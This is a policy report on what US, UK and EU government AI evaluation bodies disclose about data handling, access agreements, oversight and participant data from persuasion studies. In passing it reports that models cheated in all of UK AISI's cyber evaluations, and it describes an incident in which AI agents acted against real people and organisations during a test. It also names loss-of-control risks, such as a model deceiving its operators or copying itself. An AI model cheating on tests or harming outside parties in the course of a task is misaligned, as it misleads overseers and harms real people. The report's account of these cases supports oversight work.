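# What Government AI Evaluation Bodies Should Disclose About Data Handling and Oversight

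## What government AI evaluation bodies do and what they are asked to disclose

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and software agents, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Dangerous abilities include breaking into computer networks and guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A safeguard is weak if a user can get round it, for instance by rewording a request that the model should refuse. Testing done before the developer releases the model to the public is called pre-deployment evaluation.

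The most relevant bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the EU AI Office. Their work gives governments access to unreleased models, full records of what those models did under attack, and private companies' technical secrets. People outside government want to know what happens to this material, what rules govern it, and who checks that the rules are followed.

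### The three bodies

In November 2023, following an executive order by President Biden, the US Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and NIST (2025) described the new centre to its staff and advisers as industry's primary point of contact within the government. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST says in *Super intelligence* that it adopted the new vocabulary because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. Most documents about the centre still call it CAISI.

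NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors (hidden behaviour that an adversary could trigger). Another of its tasks is to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. This fits a little awkwardly with the testing, because the centre represents the interests abroad of companies whose products it examines.

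CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over anything. Its access depends on agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which have since been renegotiated, and on agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that the Commerce Department announced in May 2026.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, when ABC News published the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That story puts the centre's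 funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI is formally still a unit of the Commerce Department, but the story cites two former officials who said CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of plans to move three senior CAISI officials there.

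The British body also dates from November 2023. It grew out of an earlier government taskforce, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its original remit was broader than CAISI's is now. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four priorities for testing:

- abilities that could help an attacker, such as cybercrime or chemical and biological science;
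- effects on society, among them manipulation, bias and harm to privacy;
- the security of the model and its safeguards;
- loss of control, for example a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The government expected the work on social effects to draw partly on usage data and incident reports from models already in public use. These records can contain details about real people, so data handling is particularly important for this work.

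According to the same founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. Like CAISI, it works by consent. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, when he wrote its review of the year for the AISI blog.

The EU AI Office is better understood as a regulator that may test models than as a testing laboratory. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it in early 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy, and Lucilla Sioli became its first director. The office supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) under the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce that part of the Act. Acting through the office, it can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model to evaluate it. It may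 evaluate a model only if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This difference probably affects what each body is willing to publish. A developer that dislikes a disclosure by CAISI or UK AISI can stop cooperating. The EU AI Office faces less of that risk, although the Act requires its officials to protect trade secrets.

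### One evaluation, from access to report

The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, for example, began with a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute signed in August of that year. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandum gave the institute a framework for access to major new models before and after release.

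Once they have access, the two institutes give the model tasks in cybersecurity, biology and software development. In a common type of cyber task, called "capture the flag", testers hide a short piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Testers can compare the model's success rate with those of earlier models. The software keeps a transcript of each attempt, with every command the model issued and every reply it received. Someone has to read these transcripts, or at least have another program search them, because a score alone can be misleading. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

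Newer tests go further than the one on o1. UK AISI now runs simulated attacks that take many steps to complete. Under the May 2026 agreements, CAISI examines models whose developers have reduced or removed the safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that this testing takes place in classified environments, which appears to conflict with the word "unclassified" in CAISI's published mandate. The public documents do not show whether the mandate describes only part of the work or other agencies lead the classified part.

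After the tests, the evaluators talk to the developer and then publish their findings. The US institute said in 2024 that it would work with the UK institute to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes published their findings on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024, almost two weeks after the model's release, which neither had the power to delay.

Readers of the report see only the final result of this process. The agreement, the transcripts and the private feedback are also records, and someone in government decides who may see them and when to delete them.

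### CAISI's testing and the EO 14409 framework

Since the summer of 2026, the United States has had a second route, easily confused with CAISI's, for unreleased models to reach the government. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, the organisations that get early use of a model. It expressly creates no licensing requirement.

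The order assigns this scheme to other agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the officials those agencies must consult, and the order does not mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models the framework applies to, called "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified process for measuring cyber abilities. That process does not cover biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

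The two routes overlap in practice. Reuters describes CAISI as having a role in the framework but doesn't specify it. It also cites a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI. Under the order, the holders of those two posts are to be consulted on the framework. Legal responsibility for the two routes still differs, which affects where to request documents. CAISI should be able to answer for its own agreements and test data, but a request to CAISI for the framework's rules may well go to an agency that did not write them.

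### What "transparency" can mean

Calls for transparency about AI testing run together several demands, and a body can meet one while ignoring the others.

The most familiar demand is for test results, which show what a model can do. UK AISI met this demand in the spring of 2026 when it published its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that the model was the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

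Evaluation bodies are also asked to disclose the rules they use to judge models: which tasks they set, what score counts as worrying, and what follows from such a score. NIST is doing some of this publicly. It has published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027. By contrast, the threshold for a covered frontier model under EO 14409 comes from a classified process.

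Operational transparency, the subject of this report, means that an evaluation body publishes what data it collects, who may read the data, how long it keeps them, what it has agreed with developers, and who oversees its work. This matters because some failures never show up in evaluation results. A careful report on a model's cyber skills would not show whether the testers left transcripts with personal details on an insecure server, or whether the developer had a right to edit the text before publication. Still, one could fairly argue that the public needs the results far more, such as whether a model can help build a weapon.

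In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that tests by CAISI and UK AISI had led to concrete security improvements at both companies. The notice is three paragraphs long and leaves the details to blog posts by the companies that were tested. UK AISI publishes far more, though most of it concerns models and methods. The exceptions include an incident report on AI agents that acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, and an October 2026 account of changes to the security of its testing systems.

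In 2023 the UK government justified its new institute partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations". UK AISI was still publishing findings in 2026, most recently on 26 October. In the United States, the pre-release framework was unpublished. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, although NIST lists later items, including draft guidance and an August notice on a Chinese model.

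### Some legal terms

Freedom of information laws require public bodies to release records on request unless a legal ground for refusal applies. The United States passed its law in 1966 and the UK in 2000, and a 2001 EU regulation covers the Commission.

An exemption is a ground for refusing to release information (EU law calls it an exception). Typical exemptions protect national security, trade secrets and personal privacy. Officials can often withhold just the exempt lines of a document and release the rest.

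A privacy impact assessment is a document in which a public body sets out what personal data a project will use, how this could harm the people concerned, and what safeguards the body will put in place. In UK and EU law, it is called a data protection impact assessment and is required before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk.

Classification is the formal marking of information, at levels such as Secret or Top Secret, to restrict access to people who have the right security clearance and need to see it. It differs from commercial confidentiality, which usually comes from a contract or trade secret law. An evaluation body may hold both kinds of material in the same file, such as a classified test of biological knowledge and a developer's confidential description of how its model refuses to answer.

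## Why privacy advocates distrust bodies that do not disclose

The most detailed objections to secretive government AI testing come from researchers, policy groups and one democracy group. Nearly all concern the White House's plans and the EO 14409 framework, and few mention personal data. Privacy groups mostly haven't led the criticism, even though a government that tests models can end up holding transcripts, usage data and incident reports.

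### Who has objected, and to what

In May 2026, after the Trump administration announced that it would test advanced models before their release, the research institute Data & Society published *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*. The institute called government oversight long overdue, but objected that early reports of the White House's plans mentioned none of the audits, impact assessments and "fundamental data and privacy protections" that experts had wanted for years. It also objected to a proposed working group that reportedly had members only from government and industry. Privacy was one of several concerns, and the institute did not name any particular data that CAISI might mishandle.

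In August the White House said it would keep its finished framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, conceded that security review before release is reasonable, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, then proposed a test. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer these questions:

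- What makes a model "covered"?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
- What will the government tell the public, and when?

All five are questions of fair procedure, not personal data, and developers and their customers have the most at stake in the first four. De Mooy would let officials keep the technical tests classified but have them publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review. US export-control officials did something similar for encryption when they published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept their own assessment methods secret. De Mooy wrote that roughly 100 organisations already had early access, under criteria nobody outside could read. At a minimum, she wants yearly figures on how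 many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

There is little direct evidence that privacy groups distrust the evaluation bodies themselves. The clearest example of a privacy group addressing CAISI's work is supportive. In March 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and 17 other organisations submitted a joint comment on draft NIST guidance about automated tests of language models. They commended NIST and CAISI for creating consistent standards, and asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for tests suited to fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice. EPIC's summary of the comment contains nothing about how CAISI handles data.

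EPIC is much harsher about government agencies that use AI. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that a new presidential memorandum dropped an earlier framework of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards for national security AI. Other American privacy and civil liberties groups also focus on agencies that use AI. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for studies of how the NSA itself uses AI (ACLU, 2024). Two days after the president signed EO 14409, Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, testified to a congressional subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity. His *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) complains that officials classify too much and protect vendors' commercial information too broadly, which blocks oversight by Congress. That complaint would also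 apply to an evaluation body, but his main worry was agencies that use AI to assemble intimate portraits of people from scattered data.

British groups come slightly closer. In October 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from two of them, in evidence recorded in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told members that the government and its partners should be open about how they design and test AI systems. She said the group had tried freedom of information requests and "we are not getting that information", but her examples were welfare investigations and immigration enforcement. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, described national security as one of the most opaque areas of AI use. Neither witness named UK AISI.

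In Britain, Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) asks how opaque AI models in public services store and process people's data. *AI and the Public Sector*, written by Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, proposes an AI oversight authority that would be independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament. The paper covers AI that public bodies adopt, such as systems that help deliver services.

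The Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital civil liberties, is a partial exception. In September 2026 it and a policy group led an appeal to President Trump, published as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The 26 other signatories included three groups that campaign against surveillance: Restore The Fourth, Demand Progress and Fight for the Future. EPIC, the EFF and the ACLU did not sign. The coalition accepted that officials might withhold some portions of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but insisted that they release its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". This comes close to demanding operational transparency. But the coalition's reasons were public trust, fair treatment of smaller developers and Congress's need for information, and the letter does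 not mention personal data.

The democracy and policy groups object mainly to power exercised in secret. On 1 September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal basis. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that the public cannot tell whether favouritism decides who gets early access. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

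The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns of a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The complaint crosses party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that people advocate testing AI models to build public confidence, which a black-box regime fails to do. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was still asking who in government would be responsible for the classified testing.

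### The privacy argument

None of these sources makes the full privacy case against evaluation bodies, but Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, comes closest. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the government gains early access to systems trained on enormous quantities of data about ordinary citizens. Yet the president's order doesn't address what this access means for privacy. She was most concerned that the order covers only cyber risks and leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety.

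Privacy advocates argue that even when an evaluation body truthfully says it holds almost no personal data, outsiders cannot confirm this without a list of what it does hold. A body can acquire personal data when a model repeats details about real people from its training data, when testers use real documents, or when a cyber test reaches a real computer, as happened in the UK AISI incident of 2026. Pirlot de Corbion also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data which is not personal can still reveal personal data. A body could therefore misjudge its own holdings in good faith.

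She also urged the committee to ask of any dataset whether someone is reusing it for a purpose "for which it was never intended". If an evaluation body obtained chat logs to study how a model manipulates its users, the police or an immigration service might want the same logs. No source describes this happening at an evaluation body, but a published rule against such reuse would at least give outsiders a standard to hold the body to.

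Reuse can also involve security flaws. Guariglia noted that governments both attack and defend computer systems, so an agency that finds a flaw may keep it for spying instead of having it fixed. The NSA did this with the flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit that hostile actors later obtained and used. He was writing about government hacking in general, but the same concern applies to AI evaluation. A team that measures a model's hacking skill may find working attacks on real software, and an agency with a spying mission has a motive to keep them.

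Intelligence agencies take part in both American and British government AI evaluation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observed that the order is voluntary in form but builds a substantial structure, including classified benchmarks that the NSA administers. UK AISI draws some of its roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies and works with national security agencies on emerging threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When the institute changed its name in 2025, it also partnered with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated this as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

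Privacy advocates care about ties to intelligence agencies because these agencies hold other large datasets that they could combine with new material, and because they can lawfully keep more secret. EPIC was also concerned that the presidential memorandum refers to laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens", although those protections also cover noncitizens in the country. Still, an evaluation body that tests for cyberattacks and weapons needs people who understand them. Many of those people have worked in intelligence, and employing them does not show that the body has shared data with an intelligence agency.

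The last part of the argument is that some companies know more than Congress and the public. According to Protect Democracy, officials shared the framework with selected AI companies but not with Congress or the public. One unnamed official reportedly said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hickok expects companies that take part to learn how their own models score. The technology news site TNW described how the public could see less over time, as a plan for a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one and officials then declined to publish the result.

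The older NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were a similar but milder case. They did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* draws a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

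The inequality also weakens the argument for secrecy, because it is hard to maintain that rules are too dangerous for any outsider to see once several competing companies have read them. This isn't a complete answer, since the government can bind companies, but not the public, to confidentiality.

### Three precedents

The following cases help explain why people who work on privacy do not accept assurances that rules exist and that someone is checking compliance. None of the cases involved a body that tests AI models.

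From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under orders from a secret court. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The programme was secret, as was the government's interpretation of the public statute it relied on. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later The Guardian published one of the court's orders, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden. Officials then declassified documents showing that, for more than two years, the NSA had broken the court's rules on searching the records. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had not authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. The case suggests that naming an overseer is not enough, since a court and two congressional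 committees had been overseeing the programme.

**The Royal Free and DeepMind.** In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing an app that warns clinicians of acute kidney injury. The public learned of the app in early 2016, but not how much data the trust was sharing. New Scientist then obtained the agreement, which covered five years of records and included patients with no kidney trouble. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough about the use of their records for testing. The regulator did not fine the trust, and clinicians kept using the app. Of the three cases, this is the closest to AI evaluation because the purpose was a safety test and the people involved seem to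 have thought that a good purpose was enough to justify using the records.

**DOGE and federal databases.** In early 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, gained access to databases at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and other agencies. Unions, states and privacy groups, including EPIC, sued. Much of the dispute was over who had access, to which systems and with what permissions, which the agencies had not disclosed. The Treasury told Congress that the access was read-only, but an official later told a court that one staff member had briefly been given permission, by mistake, to alter a payment database. In June the Supreme Court ruled against the challengers in one case, letting DOGE use Social Security Administration records while the litigation continued. In August the agency's chief data officer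 alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without independent security oversight. The agency said it knew of no compromise of that data.

In each case, a leak, a journalist or a lawsuit revealed the facts, and the organisation had given, or could have given, an assurance that sounded adequate.

### The replies

Evaluation bodies have a good answer to much of this, because they mostly test models rather than people. The NSA wanted the phone records because they were about people, and the Royal Free's app could not work without patients' data, but a typical evaluation doesn't need personal data. Testers write most of the prompts, the model supplies the answers, and any personal detail gets in by accident. This makes abuse on the scale of the phone records programme unlikely. The answer is weaker for studies of how the public uses AI, which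 the UK government foresaw when it founded its institute. Privacy advocates can also reply that a body with almost no personal data would lose little by saying so in a short public statement.

Some of what evaluators know is dangerous. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the tests require "very sensitive knowledge". Even Hickok grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. These are reasons to keep the tests secret, which the main critics already accept. Protect Democracy explicitly asks for nothing classified. The critics want something closer to the rules a body follows than to the contents of its tests. Some operational details, such as where a body stores its transcripts, would help a thief, but a retention period or an inspector's name would not.

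CAISI probably gives the most weight to the reply that developers share less if confidentiality fails. The law firm Pillsbury explained that EO 14409 makes access to models subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, said that developers considering early review would need to assess the scope of the government's access and the safeguards during it. A developer that doubts those safeguards can decline to take part, and then the public gets no test of its model.

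Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that commercial confidentiality keeps getting in the way of holding technical systems to account, and asked the government to tackle it. Wilson Sonsini's advice also suggests that developers and privacy groups want some of the same things. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model needs to know who will see it, how the government will secure it and when the access ends. By publishing its data protocol, a body would answer many of these questions for both groups. The confidentiality argument is much stronger for the contents of a developer's files than for the rules for handling them.

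### What silence shows

When a body won't disclose how it handles data, critics sometimes conclude that it must be handling the data badly. This inference is weaker the more often well-run bodies also stay silent.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of bodies that handle data properly publish their data rules, but only 20% of bodies that mishandle data do. Bodies that mishandle data are then twice as likely not to publish (80% versus 40%), so learning that a body doesn't publish its rules doubles the odds that it mishandles data.

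Suppose strict secrecy rules apply to all of these bodies, and the shares that publish fall to 10% of sound bodies and 5% of unsound ones. An unsound body is then only about 1.06 times as likely to be silent as a sound one (95% versus 90%), so silence is almost no evidence that a body is unsound.

The table applies both cases to an observer who initially sees a 25% chance that a body is unsound. This figure is also invented.

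| Invented case | Chance of unsoundness if the body is silent | Chance of unsoundness if it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bodies are free to publish | 40% | 10% |
| Secrecy rules keep most bodies silent | 26% | 14% |

In the second case, an observer can learn something from publication but not from silence. A body that publishes its rules despite the secrecy gives the observer a reason to think better of it, assuming it follows them.

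The real cases are harder to place. Hickok and De Mooy both say that shortly after EO 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Such an instruction would silence CAISI however carefully it handled data, so its silence is poor evidence about how it treats data and better evidence about the people who gave the instruction. Withholding the EO 14409 framework looks more like a free choice, since officials admit that the text is unclassified and have shown it to companies. But government lawyers may resist releasing White House policy documents whatever they contain, which would move this case closer to the second row.

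The precedents also need care, because the public hears about secret programmes that went wrong when someone exposes them. A secret programme that handled its data properly for ten years and then deleted it would not make the news. So the three cases show that secrecy can hide serious failures, including from people whose job is to find them. They don't show how often this happens, so a starting figure of 5%, 25% or 50% remains a judgement.

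This also changes how to read the claim that missing disclosures make privacy advocates distrust these bodies. In the second row, silence raises the observer's estimate only from 25% to 26%, but the observer was already worried and still has no way to become less so. It is reasonable to withhold trust in that position, even without treating silence as proof of misconduct.

The critics' own explanations fit this reading better than the simple causal claim. Guariglia treats public distrust of AI and of government surveillance as already present, and recommends transparency to preserve what trust remains. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) refuses the administration "blind trust" because of how officials have used regulatory power and retaliated against AI companies. For these critics, distrust comes largely from the record of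 the people in charge, and non-disclosure removes the usual way to correct that distrust. Researchers have tried to find out by experiment whether disclosure would win such critics over in practice.

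## Listing the data an evaluation collects

An evaluation body cannot publish rules for data it has not listed. Making the list takes some work, because one evaluation leaves data in the test software, on the developer's servers, in a recruitment company's database and in the body's own security logs. For each kind of data, the list should state its source, who owns it or has rights over it, whether it is personal, and what harm a leak would do.

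UK and EU law define personal data as any information about a living person that could identify them, alone or combined with other information. Replacing a name with a code number makes a record safer, but the record is still personal data if somebody holds the key that links the number to the name.

### Models, questions and transcripts

The most valuable thing a body has during an evaluation is usually its access to the developer's model. Testers may send queries to the developer's servers or hold a copy of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a range from "black-box" access, where testers see only the outputs, to "white-box" access, where they can inspect the weights and the training data. The paper, written for the British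 defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, excludes government regulators from its scope.

Government bodies that evaluate AI models face risks including model theft, stolen login details and persistent access. An inventory should therefore list logins as well as files. Lawyers disagree about whether model weights count as personal data, since a model can sometimes reproduce details from its training text.

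Model versions with reduced safeguards need their own line in the list. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), about a cyber test that went wrong that July, explains that the institute had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters. The public could not buy the models in that configuration, so anyone who stole a login could have used them in ways that no customer can.

Test questions come from staff, contractors, outside experts or published question sets, and rarely contain personal data. If they leak, a developer could train a model on them, and the model's later scores would partly measure memory. An attacker could also learn something from a leaked question and marking scheme about growing a pathogen. When testers query a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. The inventory should record whether the access agreement lets the developer keep a copy.

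The test software produces the transcripts. Their ownership can be unclear, because the body wrote the questions and the developer's model generated the replies. Most would be of little use to a thief, but a few may contain a working attack on real software or wording that bypasses a safeguard. Some transcripts also contain personal data collected by accident.

### People who take part in experiments

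UK AISI has collected data about people as well as models. In its largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments on whether an AI system could change their minds about a political issue. The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, asked for a written explanation of it, and collected details such as age, education, ideology and party affiliation.

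Two later projects followed a similar pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports experiments with 7,218 participants that compared AI systems with human persuaders. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports one experiment with 8,000 people and another with 9,950. After talking to an AI system, participants could sign a real petition, for example one against facial recognition.

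The participant counts for the three projects add up to 102,145. The number of different people is probably lower, because all three projects recruited through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, and some people may have joined more than one.

Other studies asked about participants' private lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK residents to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, usually about their health, career or relationships. Some versions of the chatbot received the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The researchers then used other AI models to grade the conversations, for instance on how serious the person's problem was.

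*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a study that enrolled 2,028 people for four weeks of weekday conversations with an AI system, about half of them on emotional and personal subjects, and another 1,803 for shorter experiments. The month-long participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. For about half of these participants, GPT-4o also summarized earlier conversations, noting facts, preferences and emotions, so that the chatbot could appear to remember them. An inventory has to list such summaries separately, because they can remain after the transcript is deleted.

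Much of this material is data on health and political opinions, which UK law gives extra protection. A leak could show an employer what someone privately thinks about immigration, or that they scored high for depression. Members of small groups are easier to identify. The human persuaders in the 2026 study included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the researchers estimated how persuasive each one was. Someone who follows competitive debating could probably match a few of those records to names.

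Participants in all three persuasion projects gave informed consent, though researchers who study influence cannot tell people everything in advance. In the petition experiments, the AI system had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, and the researchers debriefed participants afterwards. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

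Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the 2025 persuasion study, as did AISI's internal Research Assurance Board. For the petition experiments, the researchers name only AISI's board. Even if an internal board reviews a project carefully, outsiders would want to know whether anyone else reviewed it, and an inventory can list the reviewers in a few words.

The list should also show where the data went after collection. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o that predicted which reply would be most persuasive. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which requires uploading the conversations to the company. About half of the training conversations came with the participant's initial opinion, written explanation, and demographic and political details. The consent form stated that participants might talk to an AI model, but the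 paper's main text does not specify whether the form mentioned training one.

In the petition experiments, the researchers sent participants' messages to the AI models through OpenRouter, an outside service, but they did not store the names or email addresses of people who signed a petition. Those went straight to the petition website.

The 2026 comparison with human persuaders contains the clearest public statement about keeping the conversations private. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and withheld the others under an AISI policy against sharing transcripts with third parties. They explained that transcripts "often contain personal data" and that someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train persuasive models. The policy may be consistent with the earlier upload to OpenAI, because data protection law does not treat a company that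 processes data on a body's instructions as a third party. But a participant who read the policy might not expect such an upload.

The main texts of that paper and the 2025 study give no deletion date for the transcripts. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations on political issues. They could therefore still match new answers to old ones, presumably through Prolific's participant codes.

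AISI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) covers only people who visit the website or write to the institute, so it doesn't fill the gap. It dates from 19 November 2024, about two weeks before the 2025 persuasion study began collecting data. A separate AISI notice (2024) covers job applicants. Participants may well have learned more from their consent forms, but a public inventory would let everyone else check what data the study collected.

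### Conversations from real users

Privacy depends most on whether any evaluation body receives real users' conversations from developers. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and unlike Prolific participants, they have not signed up for government research. If their conversations leaked, they could lose a job or be blackmailed.

No public source appears to show whether developers give users' conversations to UK AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. In 2023 the UK government expected to use data from models already in public use, but it did not say that this would include the text of conversations. AISI's list of posts, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, announces partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, but no entry mentions a developer handing over users' conversations. This is only weak evidence that no developer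 has done so, since a body might not announce such an arrangement.

In June 2026, AISI introduced RealityTest, a set of tests based on how real users ask an AI system whether it is human. That description comes close to identifying the data collected, but it would fit both conversations with recruited volunteers and records from a developer.

Evaluators have a good research reason to want records of real conversations. Luettgau and colleagues studied single, structured conversations with members of the general public, partly for ethical and safety reasons, and acknowledged that the most serious concerns involve intensive use or people in crisis. Research with paid volunteers may never show what a chatbot says in those situations, but a developer's records might.

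Evaluation bodies can learn a good deal without reading anyone's chats. AISI has studied how people use AI agents by analysing 177,000 of the tools available to those agents. Developers could also report usage statistics, such as the share of conversations that concerned health, without supplying any of the conversations. Such statistics are not personal data unless the groups are so small that a reader could identify someone.

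An evaluation body could say in one sentence whether it has ever received users' conversations and, if so, how many, from which kinds of service, and whether the developer removed names first. Removing names alone would not make the conversations anonymous, because people describe their jobs, towns and families in them.

### Personal data that nobody asked for

A test that seeks no personal data can still collect some. A language model may reproduce a passage from its training text exactly if the passage is distinctive or appears many times. If the passage came from somebody's CV, the model could give out a real phone number in reply to a question that didn't ask for one. A model with reduced safeguards may also answer questions about named people that the public version would refuse.

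A model's output is partly random, so a memorised detail may appear in one run and not in the next. Suppose a question produces a memorised phone number in 10% of runs. If testers run it five times, the chance that the phone number appears at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A reviewer who reads only one of the five transcripts has a 10% chance of seeing it. Over many such questions, the reviewer would catch only about a quarter of those that had produced a phone number.

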